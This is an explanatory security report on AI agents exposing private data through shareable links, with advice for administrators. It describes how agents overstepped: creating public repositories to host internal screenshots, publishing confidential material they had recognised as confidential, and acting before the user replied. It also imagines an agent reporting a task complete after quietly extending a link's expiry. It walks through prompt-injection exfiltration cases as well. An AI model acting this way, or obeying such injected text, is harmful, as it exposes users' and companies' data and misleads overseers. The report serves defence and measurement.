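Commercial products add approval prompts, which the eBay assistant did not have. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents in *Takedown*. They did not name the agents because they were still reporting flaws to the makers. They intercepted messages between the agents and their models, and studied the agents' code where they could get it.

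Four of the eight agents had a built-in tool for fetching web pages. One of them could fetch pages and read files anywhere on the computer without asking the user, so a malicious page could make it read a private file and send out the contents in a URL it fetched.

Removing the fetch tool would not have been enough. Another agent had no such tool but could draw diagrams that included images from any website. In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious issue in a code repository got this agent to read an API key from a settings file and put it in an image's address. The key left the computer when the agent drew the diagram.

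Approval prompts also depended on which tool the agent used. One agent always asked before using its own fetch tool, but it let the makers of add-on tools decide whether to ask. Lee and colleagues checked ten of the most popular extensions that supplied such tools, and seven of them, including Microsoft's web search extension, ran without approval.

Four of the eight agents could leak files from anywhere on the user's computer without any approval. The study shows what the agents permitted in 2025, not how often an attack works. Some makers told the researchers that the behaviour was intended, and some may have changed their products since.

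The study also found that five of the agents could run any command an attacker chose, again without approval. This finding may matter more for links, because on a developer's machine with cloud credentials, an attacker could use such a command to create a signed URL for any file those credentials can read.

### Link previews in messaging apps

An agent can leak data through a link without fetching it, because many messaging apps fetch links automatically. When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the app requests the page to show a title and picture under the message. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (August 2024), Willison passed on Rehberger's warning that an attacker could use these previews to steal data. The agent posts a link to the attacker's site with private data at the end of the address, and the app sends that data to the attacker when it requests the page.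 Software that posts to Slack can turn previews off for each message.

*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a public website that PromptArmor used in February 2026 to test how common the problem was. People could try their own combination of agent and messaging app, and the site logged each preview request and any data that came with it. Visitors could then report which agent had posted the address, or that no preview had appeared. PromptArmor itself found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people talk to through messaging apps, leaked data through Telegram with default settings. One line in OpenClaw's configuration file turns the previews off.

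Apostol, in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, and Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* give results for other combinations:

| Messaging app | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Vulnerable, with the most reports |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Vulnerable |
| Slack | Cursor's bot | Vulnerable |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Vulnerable by default |
| Slack | Claude | Less vulnerable |
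| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Less vulnerable |

Slack and OpenClaw each appear on both sides, so an administrator has to test the combination the company uses. The ranking is less informative because it counts reports from people who chose to visit the site, and Teams may come first partly because more people tested it.

A preview can deliver a share link to an attacker only if the agent puts the share link inside a URL on the attacker's site. If the agent posts the share link by itself in a private chat, the app requests the preview from the document service, and the attacker sees nothing.

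Attackers are still finding methods that need no click from the user. On 5 December 2026, Fadilpašić reported three more, together called ReLeak, that steal data from Copilot (*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*).

### Tests in which the agent also made the link

The eBay experiment, the coding agent study and the preview tests all measured requests that carry data. Nobody appears to have published how often an injected agent creates a share link or a signed URL and sends it out. The nearest evidence comes from the Devin demonstration, a similar one on an agent called Manus, and PromptArmor's demonstrated attack on Copilot Cowork.

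Manus included a password-protected code editor that users could open in a browser. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how Rehberger hid instructions at the end of a PDF and asked Manus to summarise it. Manus made the editor public, found the password in a configuration file, and opened an address on Rehberger's site that contained the editor's URL and password. Rehberger then logged in and had full control of the machine.

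The Copilot Cowork attack most resembled an ordinary theft of office documents. PromptArmor told the agent that the download links were for a document preview service. The user had asked only for a recap of the week's work, and the exact wording of that request did not matter. The user could later open a list of the agent's actions, but it did not show what the agent had put in the Teams message.

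PromptArmor first ran the attack with Microsoft's software choosing between two Claude models, then repeated it with the more capable one, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

The example key in the eBay paper is 20 characters long, and the secret in a share link can be 22. This suggests that an agent able to leak the key in a web address could leak the secret just as easily. Stealing data through a link takes an extra step, because the agent must first create or obtain the link. The small eBay model failed more often when there were extra steps. Copilot Cowork, with much stronger models, completed the whole sequence in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a true success rate of around one half.

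A theft by link can also fail if the link expires before the attacker uses it. A password sent in an address works until someone changes it, but Microsoft's download links may expire within minutes. In PromptArmor's attack, the links reach the attacker when the user reads the Teams message, so if the user doesn't read it until the next morning, they might no longer work. Scheduling a weekly recap in Cowork makes a long delay more likely, because the user may be away from the screen when it runs, but it also repeats the attack every week.

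## Estimate whether a secret link will stay secret

An outsider can get a secret link by guessing it or by finding a copy. The chance of guessing it is easy to calculate and negligible for most links made today. The chance that a copy leaks depends on how many people and systems see the link, and making the secret longer doesn't reduce it.

### The odds of guessing a link

Suppose a service gives each link a secret made of random bits. With 32 bits there are 2^32 possible secrets, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that one guess succeeds is the number of live links divided by the number of possible secrets, so:

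```
expected hits = guesses × live links / 2^bits
```

Turned round, the formula gives the average number of guesses an attacker needs for each hit, which is 2^bits divided by the number of live links. In October 2026, researchers found about 6,800 links that people had made with Muse, Meta's personal agent. For a service with that many live links, the results are:

```
32 bits:    4,294,967,296 / 6,800 = about 632,000 guesses per hit
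128 bits:   3.4 × 10^38 / 6,800   = about 5 × 10^34 guesses per hit
```

In *Gone in Six Characters*, Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016) used 189 computers to test short links and found that one computer could sustain 2.6 guesses a second. At that rate, one computer would make 632,000 guesses in 2.8 days, and all 189 would make them in 21 minutes. That many guesses would have a 63% chance of at least one hit. With 128 random bits in the link, a million guesses a second would produce one hit in about 1.6 × 10^21 years.

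The number of live links to use in the estimate depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who will take any private file can count every live link on the service. One who wants a particular firm's contracts may have only one link to hit, and with a 32-bit secret could need all 4.3 billion guesses, which would take the 189 computers 101 days. A popular service is easier to attack at random than a small one, because doubling the live links has the same effect as removing one bit from the secret. Tennison recommends at least 120 random bits, which leaves plenty of room for growth. With a billion live links and a million guesses a second, an attacker would still wait about 42 trillion years for a hit.

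An administrator can estimate the number of bits from a few sample links. Each character adds 4 bits if the secret uses only digits and the letters a to f, and about 6 bits if it mixes digits with capital and small letters. This is an upper limit, because some characters may be predictable. The administrator can check for this by creating several links in a row and seeing which parts change. Tennison warns against numbering links in sequence, because anyone can then find the next link by adding 1. She also recommends version 4 of the UUID, a standard format for identifiers, because other versions contain too little randomness.

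Agents can misjudge how hard a link is to guess when they choose the address themselves. Suppose an agent with a command line uploads a file to a public folder and names it "board-pack-7381" to keep it obscure. The four digits allow 10,000 possibilities, or about 13 bits, and an attacker who guesses the first part can try them all in just over an hour from one computer. The software that creates the link should choose the secret with a secure random number generator rather than rely on a model to make up something random.

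### How researchers scanned shortened links

Georgiev and Shmatikov showed that shortening a secret link can make it guessable. At the time, Microsoft's OneDrive offered to shorten share links through bit.ly, a service that redirects anyone who opens a short link to the matching long one. OneDrive's long links contained a key that nobody could realistically guess, but anyone who guessed the short link received the long link, including the key.

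The short addresses ended in six or seven letters and digits. Six characters allow about 57 billion combinations, or roughly 36 bits. Georgiev and Shmatikov tried 100 million random six-character codes, and 42% of them led to links because bit.ly had already used a large share of the combinations. Seven-character codes should have been 62 times harder to guess, but almost all of them began with a 1, so the extra character added little. Of another 100 million guesses, this time at seven-character codes, 29% led to links.

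Most of these links led to ordinary web pages. Among the six-character codes, 19,524 pointed to OneDrive, and 11,824 of those still worked. That is one working link for every 8,500 guesses, so a single computer would have found one about every 54 minutes. The seven-character codes led to another 35,541 working links. Georgiev and Shmatikov estimated that renting enough computers to scan every link bit.ly had ever shortened would cost about $36,700.

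One link often exposed much more than the file someone meant to share. The long address contained an account number and the key, and anyone could put these into a standard address for the account's top folder. That page listed the other files shared under the same key. Starting from about 24,200 of the working links, Georgiev and Shmatikov found 1.3 million files that anyone could open. They recorded names and file types without reading the files. About 7% of the accounts also had a folder that any visitor could write to, and OneDrive would copy anything put there to the owner's computers.

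Google Maps used five-character codes in its short links, and a scan of 7% of the possible codes found 24 million links. These included more than 16,000 sets of directions between a hospital and a home address. In one case, the researchers could work out the full name and age of a woman who had shared directions to a Planned Parenthood clinic.

Georgiev and Shmatikov told Google about the problem on 15 September 2015, and within six days new map links had codes of 11 or 12 characters. At the rate Google then allowed a free user, one account would have needed about 400 years to find a link with an 11-character code. Microsoft heard about the problem in May 2015 and replied in August that the sharing feature "appears by design". It removed the shortening option in March 2016 but said the research had played no part in that decision. The method for listing an account's other files stopped working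 at about the same time. Existing short links could still be guessed when the study came out.

These numbers describe services as they were ten years ago, but shorteners are still common and an agent may use one to tidy a message. Tennison advises against passing a capability URL through a shortener whose links are easier to guess than the original. If an agent has a shortening tool, the administrator should use the short code's bits in the formula, since the long secret no longer protects the file.

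### How copies of a link get out

Tennison lists the places where a capability URL can end up, and browser makers have since closed or narrowed a few of these routes.

| Route | Who can get the address | What browsers have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Referrer header | Other websites that the page links to or loads images from | Chrome (since 2020) and Firefox (since 2021) normally send only the site's name |
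| Other companies' scripts on the page | The companies that supply the scripts | Nothing, because a script can read the page's full address |
| Server and application logs | Staff who can read the logs | Nothing |
| Browser history, syncing and add-ons | Other users of the computer, the syncing service, or the add-on's maker | Little |
| Phishing checks | The browser's maker | Chrome's standard setting sends part of a hash; its enhanced setting can send the address |
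| Pasting into a search box by mistake | The search engine | Little |
| The address bar on a shared screen | Anyone watching | Safari normally shows only the site's name |
| Email, chat and forwarding | Recipients, mail services, and anyone with a backup | Outside the browser's control |

The referrer header was once the most worrying of these. When a page loads an image from another website, the browser uses this header to tell that website which page the request came from. Browsers used to send the page's full address, so a private document with an outside image could reveal its secret link to the other website. Browsers now normally send only the name of the site that hosts the document. That site can still choose to have the full address sent, and an agent that fetches pages with its own software may not follow browsers' rules.

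Designers can also put the secret after a # sign in the address. Browsers leave that part out of the requests they send, so it appears in neither the referrer header nor the server's logs. Scripts on the page can still read it, and anyone who copies the full link into an email copies the secret too.

Agents also leave copies of a new link in the model's input, in their answers, and usually in a saved history of the conversation. At the firm with the contracts assistant, the same link might be in the user's chat, in the firm's record of tool calls, and in the account of an outside company that helps the firm monitor its agents. Anyone who can read one of these can open the contracts while the link works.

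A rough calculation shows how quickly the copies add up. Suppose a link exists in 20 places, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it to an outsider before it expires:

```
chance of a leak = 1 - 0.99^20 = 18%
```

If each copy of a link has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 copies leaks is 87%. The 1% is invented, and real copies do not leak independently, because one forwarded email can create dozens more. The length of the secret does not affect the calculation, so a company can lower the chance only by making fewer copies, protecting them better, or letting the link expire sooner.

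Expiry helps less against someone who is already watching. Tennison gives the example of a password-reset link that works for 15 minutes. That is short enough for most purposes, but an attacker who can read the victim's email as it arrives could still use the link in time.

### Meta Muse's searchable links

The links from Meta's agent Muse were long enough to be hard to guess, but they still became easy to find. Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users chat with the agent, which works on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. They can connect it to their email and calendars, and they can share what it produces through a link that anyone can open and that, according to Meta's help page, does not expire.

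A web address begins with a hostname, which identifies the site, followed by a path, which identifies a page on it. Most share links keep the secret in the path, but Muse put it in the hostname. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that Muse gave each shared conversation its own hostname, made from the conversation's title and a random identifier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, repeats the security company Claroc's invented example of a hostname beginning "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3".

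For Muse, the secret was the hostname, which a browser looks up in the Domain Name System (DNS) before it opens a page. The lookup returns the server's numeric address, and the DNS server that receives the hostname may keep a record of it. The lookup does not include the path, and an encrypted connection hides the path from the network. M3AAWG's *Passive DNS*, a short guide from an industry group that fights online abuse, describes services that collect successful lookups and the answers to them. Security teams search these archives when they investigate attacks and phishing. The better services combine lookups from many large servers to protect the privacy of the people asking, but the combined records still include the hostname.

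Claroc searched a commercial archive for hostnames under Meta's domain for Muse content. After removing entries from unrelated scanning, it had more than 6,800 share links. *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (Human Resources Director, 2026) quotes Claroc's researchers as writing, "It took one query." They did not have to guess anything or get past a login. They could also tell from the titles what many pages contained before opening them, which would help a thief pick the valuable ones.

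Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were harmless, such as small firms' price quotes and event calendars, but it described six that contained sensitive information:

- a marketing company's revenue review, marked for its chief executive;
- a small-business owner's loan application;
- a workplace's holiday calendar for the year, with employees' names;
- a to-do list with a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number;
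- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income;
- notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI laboratory, including the name of an internal contact and the time of the meeting.

Claroc pointed out that lists like the holiday calendar are useful to con artists. Someone who knows that the finance director is away this week can write a more convincing email in the director's name.

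Meta had used a robots.txt file to ask search engines and AI crawlers to stay away from the shared pages. Crawlers can ignore this file, and it doesn't affect DNS archives. A basic program that requested a page received very little, because the conversation loaded through a script. But anyone with an ordinary browser could see everything without logging in.

Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Meta suspended sharing on 20 October, after Ars Technica had asked about the links. None of the 40 previously open pages checked that day still worked. Sharing was back by 23 October. According to Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026), Meta gave every previously shared item a new address, and visitors to an old link see a note telling them to ask the owner for the new one. This repair is sensible because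 it cancels the exposed links without forcing people to recreate their pages.

Some information remained exposed after the links stopped working. The DNS archives still contain the titles, and a title that names a person and a loan may be damaging even without the page. Claroc also found more than 75 saved Muse pages on urlscan.io, a public service that opens web pages and records what it finds. Meta can switch off its own pages, but this doesn't delete copies others have saved.

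The 6,800 figure counts hostnames, so it is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Claroc did not contact the owners, and some may not have minded anyone reading their pages. It found no evidence of misuse, though it could not tell whether anyone else had made the same search. The total may be too low, because an archive can include a link only after someone has opened it through a DNS server that the archive covers. Meta says the problem affected only "artifacts", its name for items that Muse produces, while Claroc and most news reports describe shared conversations.

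Users had asked Muse for these links, and nobody had tricked it with a prompt injection. The users may have wrongly assumed that a link sent to one person would stay with that person. Cornelißen notes that Muse offered no other way to share, so someone who wanted a colleague to see a loan application had to create a page that anyone with the link could open. An agent that creates links on its own initiative would expose data in the same way, and its user might not know the link existed.

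An administrator can check a company's tools for this fault in a few minutes by creating a test link and looking at everything before the first single slash. If that part contains an identifier or a title, it will be exposed to DNS servers. Tools that host web pages or small apps are the most likely to have this problem, because giving each page or app its own hostname lets browsers keep one user's page from interfering with another's. If the service also obtains a separate security certificate for each hostname, the hostname will appear in public certificate logs even before anyone opens the link. Such services should put the secret in the path and leave the title out of the address.

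The company also has to know which tools its staff use. Employees could sign up for Muse without an administrator's approval, and none of the exposed pages came from a company's official use of it. In a 2026 survey by the security company Kiteworks, cited in *Human Resources Director*, 65% of organisations said they had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data.

### Shared chats in search engines

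In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had created share links and ticked a box that let search engines find the chats. OpenAI removed the box at the end of July, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. It also worked to remove the conversations from search results.

Anthropic's Claude had a similar problem a year later, although its users had not ticked any such box. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that Reddit users noticed the chats first and that at least 200 appeared in Google's results. *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) describes meeting notes, people's addresses and the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The material also included projects that people had built with Claude,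 such as a therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to analyse medical bills.

*Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had never given search engines a list of shared chats, so the links had probably come from public posts by users. This is plausible because search engines find pages by following links, and a single public page containing the secret address is enough. Someone other than the link's creator may post it. For example, a user could share a chat with a friend, who then puts the link in a forum post because the answer was useful. Chats that nobody had shared did not appear in search results, and Google no longer seemed to list the shared ones when Horne wrote.

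Each of the three services required less action from the user than the one before for a shared link to become searchable. A ChatGPT user had to agree to make the link searchable, and a Claude link had to appear somewhere public. A Muse link became searchable through normal use, when the intended recipient opened it.

Websites can ask search engines not to list a page by adding a "noindex" instruction. Blocking the page in robots.txt can defeat this, because a search engine that doesn't open the page can't read the instruction and may still list the address if it finds it elsewhere. Making links expire quickly is more dependable. Georgiev and Shmatikov report that Google indexed links Uber's customers had posted to show friends when they would arrive, which revealed exact addresses from rides between 2013 and 2015. Uber solved this by making the links expire after 48 hours.

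Agents could cause search engines to index more share links, because many agents write in public places. If an agent posts a share link in a public code repository, a search engine could find the link within days, even if no attacker was watching.

### Links that open too much

The damage from a leaked link depends on what it opens and for how long. In the largest case described here, Microsoft's AI researchers deliberately published a link in a public GitHub repository so that other people could download some image-recognition models. The link was an Azure shared access signature, and its secret was far too long to guess. But the link gave access to the entire storage account instead of only the models.

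The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 and announced its discovery that September. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files, although they only needed to download them. An attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which other researchers would then have downloaded from a source they trusted.

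The researchers had first published the link on 20 July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone renewed it until October 2051. Wiz reported it to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, so the private files were open for nearly three years. Microsoft said no customer data had been exposed. It also admitted its own scanning system had detected the link earlier, but someone had wrongly marked the warning as a false alarm. Afterwards it extended the scanning to look for signatures with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates.

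A short expiry would have limited the damage only if nobody had renewed the link. The original limit was already 14 months, and when it ran out, the easiest way to restore the downloads was to choose a date so distant that the problem would never return. An agent told to fix a broken download could easily do the same, replacing the expired link with one that has the longest lifetime available and reporting the task complete.

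To quickly find the links that would do the most damage if they leaked, an administrator can multiply the number of files each link exposes by the number of days it works. If the contracts assistant shares one contract for one day, the result is 1. If it shares the whole folder of a thousand contracts for a year, the result is 365,000, although both requests may have begun with a user who wanted to read one document. The measure is crude, since one payroll file may matter more than every contract in the folder. It also leaves out whether a link lets people change or delete files, which the administrator should consider separately.

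Public storage buckets have no secret to protect them, so an attacker only needs to find the bucket's name. People tend to choose names that describe the contents, often the company's name followed by a word such as "backup" or "reports". An attacker could combine 10,000 company names with 1,000 common endings to make a list of 10 million names, equivalent to a secret of about 23 bits. At the speed of Georgiev and Shmatikov's 189 computers, checking the whole list would take less than six hours. Amazon S3 also returns different errors for nonexistent and private buckets, so the attacker can learn which private buckets exist and check later whether a person or an agent has made them public.

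## Measure how often agents publish private data when nobody attacks

Agents sometimes publish private data without being attacked, and a company needs to know roughly how often before it decides how much to spend on prevention. Some researchers have searched the public internet for material that agents put there, which can prove that agents do this at real companies. Others have given agents simulated office tasks and counted the leaks to get a rate, but that rate applies only to the tasks they chose.

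### PixelLeak: screenshots in public repositories

The clearest evidence from real companies is PixelLeak, the exposure of before-and-after screenshots that Glow reported on 29 September 2026. On GitHub, reviewers read a proposed change on a page called a pull request. A person can drag an image into that page in a browser, but GitHub's command-line program, gh, could only write text. Agents therefore put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request. Developers saw the images in the pull request and had little reason to ask where the agents had stored them.

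The 13,000 images came from over 300 organisations and were spread across more than 900 repositories. In 93% of cases, an employee had created the repository under their own username. A security team that checks only its company's GitHub organisation would miss these, so an audit has to include employees' personal accounts. Tools that scan code for passwords don't help much either, because they only read text.

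A developer at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent posted screenshots containing a utility company's billing records, and the screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agent found gitshot and used it to work around the limits of gh. Gitshot images from one financial services firm showed the firm's console for moving money, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. Heaton (2026) notes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that gitshot's documentation includes a warning that its repository is public.

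Agents at one software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the workaround as a skill, a reusable instruction file that agents load for similar tasks. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. A saved skill makes the mistake more likely to recur than improvising does, because agents keep following the file until someone removes it.

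Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The test project was a Minesweeper game in a private repository. The user asked for a new header colour and to see the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub fetches images for pull requests without logging in, so images from a private repository would look broken to reviewers. It also aimed to keep extra files out of the project's repository. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo".

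In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considers whether reviewers could see the images but never mentions that everyone else could too. The agent called this the only way to meet both conditions, but it could have attached the screenshots to a release in the private repository and given reviewers a plain link to download them, or told the developer that it was stuck. It may have seen no reason for caution because a Minesweeper header is harmless, but the manufacturer's agent did the same with real billing records.

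### Why 13,000 images do not give a rate

Glow's count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many screenshots agents had to show to reviewers. If the total was 100,000, then 13% became public. If it was 10 million, 0.13% did. Agents that shared the image privately, or said they could not attach it, left nothing for Glow to find.

Agents also made fewer separate decisions than there were images. The average repository held about 14 images, and the software vendor alone accounts for more than a thousand. People made some of the decisions too, since a developer who installs gitshot has chosen public uploads, whether or not they read the warning.

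Heaton points out that Glow sells software for controlling agents and has not published how it found or counted the images. The Hacker News, a security news site, independently found about 130 public repositories that gitshot had created. According to Heaton, it also confirmed from gitshot's code that the program publishes to a public repository by default. These findings support Glow's explanation and a small part of its count.

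Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the same limitation. It counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but not the tasks that went well, so it can't give a failure rate. Cyera also sells data security software. A company can measure the rate for its own agents, because it has records of how many pull requests they opened with screenshots and can check where each image is stored.

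### Cyberhaven's publishing test

In November 2026 the data security company Cyberhaven reported a simulation in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 runs. The agents' task, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), was to prepare and publish a report on six months of a product's performance. They could read internal documents with relevant information, including board papers and customer data that Cyberhaven had marked as confidential. A run counted as a disclosure if any confidential information became public, whether the agent published a whole file or copied a fact into the new report.

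The Taiwanese news report *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (商傳媒, 2026) lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed information in 57 of their 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16. That leaves 30 disclosures in the other 40 runs (75%), which were presumably by Claude and GPT-6.1. The agents often identified information as confidential during the task and then published it.

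According to 商傳媒, leaks occurred even though the prompt explicitly asked for confidentiality. Neither account gives results for runs without that instruction, so they don't show how much it helped.

The agents could ask a simulated user for permission, but the user always told them to use their own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied. A more careful user could have prevented at most 18 of the leaks by answering differently, so an approval step that relies on the agent to point out the problem would have missed most of them.

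Cyberhaven classified the results with software, and people reviewed 29 of the runs. The reviewers confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's classification in 26. The three disagreements give no reason to think that 87 is too high.

All 100 runs used the same task in the same imaginary company, so 87% is a fairly precise figure for that task, but another task could easily give 20%. This task also made leaking unusually tempting, because the agent was supposed to publish something and the confidential documents contained useful material for it. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the result, since it launched a product called Agentic Data Security on 5 November (Cyberhaven, 2026), less than three weeks before news of the test appeared. The test didn't include the product, so the results don't show whether it would help.

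### CI-Work: choosing what to leave out

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 125 office tasks. In each, the agent must search simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, then send someone the information they need without including anything they shouldn't see. The test follows contextual integrity, a theory that privacy depends on who receives information and in what setting. In a failure described in LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), an agent negotiating a software renewal gave the vendor useful figures on current usage, but it also revealed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of licences it needed.

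Each task normally had four essential items and four sensitive ones. Fu and colleagues measured three things:

- leakage, the share of sensitive items that the agent disclosed;
- violation, the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one sensitive item;
- conveyance, the share of essential items that it passed on.

An agent that disclosed one of the four sensitive items in every task would have a leakage rate of 25% and a violation rate of 100%. Across the nine models, violation rates ranged from 16% to 51%. The table shows four of the models, including those with the highest and lowest rates.

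| Model | Violation, all tasks | Violation, outside recipients | Conveyance, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 15% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 8% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 17% | 93% |
| Grok-3 | 51% | 46% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1's low violation rate is less impressive because the model also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Only 25 tasks, a fifth of the total, had a recipient outside the company, and those matter most for data leaks. Seven of the nine models had lower violation rates on them than overall, but with so few tasks, GPT-4.1's 8% amounts to about two failures.

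Fu and colleagues found that models with higher conveyance tended to leak more, but the correlation was 0.40, so conveyance accounts for only about 16% of the variation in leakage (0.40 squared). LeadDev's summary, "More capability means more leakage", is too strong. GPT-4.1 passed on more than 99% of the essential items to outside recipients and had the lowest violation rate with those recipients. Within the GPT-4.1 family, however, the larger models leaked more than the smaller ones.

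GPT-5's violation rate rose under ordinary user instructions, such as when the user stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. The rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult without checking them for sensitive material. The agent also passed on less of the essential information in these runs.

Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate from 28% to 21%, but also reduced conveyance from 93% to 81%. A more detailed prompt, which asked it to consider the sender, the recipient and whether each item was appropriate, gave a violation rate of 22% and conveyance of 85%. With either prompt, a company's agents would still leak data in about one task in five, and they would do less useful work.

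GPT-5.2 generated much of the test and also judged the results. Its judgements agreed with people's 83% to 91% of the time. One wrongly flagged item makes a task with no leak count as a violation, so if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of sensitive items, a model that leaked nothing would appear to fail about 11% of tasks. The lowest violation rates are therefore the least certain. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

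### VisualLeakBench: copying text out of screenshots

Agents also read screenshots, and they can copy private details from an image into a message. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in April 2026 with GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) and Grok 4.20 (xAI). It used 50 synthetic images, each containing a private detail such as a card number, a password or an API key. In one task the agent could save useful details in a note, and in the other it could email them to an operations inbox.

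The agents copied the exact private text into the note or email in 309 of 392 usable runs (79%). For emails alone, the rate was 71%. The agents repeated the text in their reply to the user in only 3 of those runs, so checking only the replies would have missed nearly all of the copying. When the agents could search the web instead, they put the private text into a search in only 2 of 200 runs (1%).

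Wang and colleagues then told the models not to transcribe personal data and to refuse when in doubt. The rate fell to 2%, a much larger improvement than the prompts achieved in *CI-Work*. One likely reason is that a card number is easier to recognise than a negotiating position. But the prompt prevented leaks mostly by stopping the agents from doing the task. They used no tool in 376 of 399 runs, and in 8 of the 23 runs where they did use one, they still copied the private text.

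The 79% figure measures copying, not exposure to outsiders, because an operations inbox may belong to the same company. It could also understate the copying, since Wang and colleagues counted only exact matches and would have missed paraphrases.

### Different tests measure different mistakes

These results can't be averaged or ranked, because the researchers counted different things.

| Researchers | What they counted | Result | Would outsiders see it? | Commercial interest |
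|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Internal images in public repositories | Over 13,000, with no rate | Yes | Sells controls for agents |
| Cyberhaven | Runs that made confidential information public | 87 of 100 | Yes, if the task were real | Sells data security software |
| Fu and colleagues | Tasks with at least one sensitive item disclosed | 16% to 51%, depending on the model | In a fifth of the tasks | Most work at Microsoft, which sells office agents |
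| Wang and colleagues | Runs that copied private text into a note or email | 79% | Not necessarily | None stated; all are at universities |

The agents in PixelLeak put screenshots in the wrong place. Their developers wanted reviewers to see the images, which would have been fine in the private pull request. In Cyberhaven's test, the user wanted a public report, but the agent included information that didn't belong in it.

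The two mistakes need different remedies. Giving Cyberhaven's agents less to read would have helped, but a private place to put the report would not, since the report had to be public. An agent that receives only approved sales figures can't publish the board papers. This restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful, because someone has to choose the figures and the agent may miss a relevant document. That is reasonable for a public report, but it would be much too restrictive for an assistant whose job is to search a company's files for its staff.

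### Give the agent a private way to share

A capable agent that has no private way to finish a task may well find a public one. Giving it a private way is therefore a security control, and unlike most such controls, it makes the agent more useful.

GitHub has now added the way to upload images that was missing in PixelLeak. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 September that version 2.99.0 of gh has an `--attach` option, which uploads an image or video from the computer directly to a pull request, issue or comment. The option is available on all GitHub plans, but Heaton notes that it does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, so agents there still can't upload images this way.

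An administrator should check that the agent's credentials work with the new --attach option. Agents often use tokens that GitHub issues to automated apps instead of a person's login. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that version 2.103.2, from 23 October, changed how gh handles these tokens and left GitHub's server to decide which ones may attach files. With an older version, --attach might fail and the agent might go back to using a public repository. An administrator could check for this in a few minutes by asking the agent to attach a harmless image to a private pull request.

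Private ways to upload images existed even before GitHub's update. Ecosyste.ms' *gh-attach* (2026) lists an add-on from April 2026 that gives uploaded images the same visibility as the repository. Another add-on, *gh-image*, comes packaged as a skill for agents. But an agent looking for a way to post a screenshot could just as easily find gitshot. A company will get more predictable results if it chooses the tool and names it in the instructions its agents load.

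The same approach works outside software development. An administrator can list what people regularly ask agents to show or send to others, then check whether the agent has a private way to do each task. If the contracts assistant can share a document only through an open link, it will probably create one whenever someone asks it to send a contract to a colleague. Users of Meta's Muse likewise had no other way to share.

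Removing the public route is also worthwhile, because an agent may use it even when a private one exists. But if a company only blocks public repositories, its agents may start uploading screenshots to a paste site, where the company can't find or delete them. It is safer to supply the private route first and then remove the permission to publish.

Old workarounds can also outlast the problem that caused them. The software vendor's saved skill included an instruction to upload screenshots to a public repository, and updating gh would not change it. Someone has to find and delete the file, along with any copies in other projects.

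## Limit outbound traffic and restrict access at the storage service

An allowlist names the outside systems an agent's machine may contact and blocks everything else. It works well against an agent that sends data straight to an attacker. It does much less against shareable links, because the person who opens the link is on another network. To stop that person from downloading the data, a company has to set rules at the storage service.

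### What an allowlist misses

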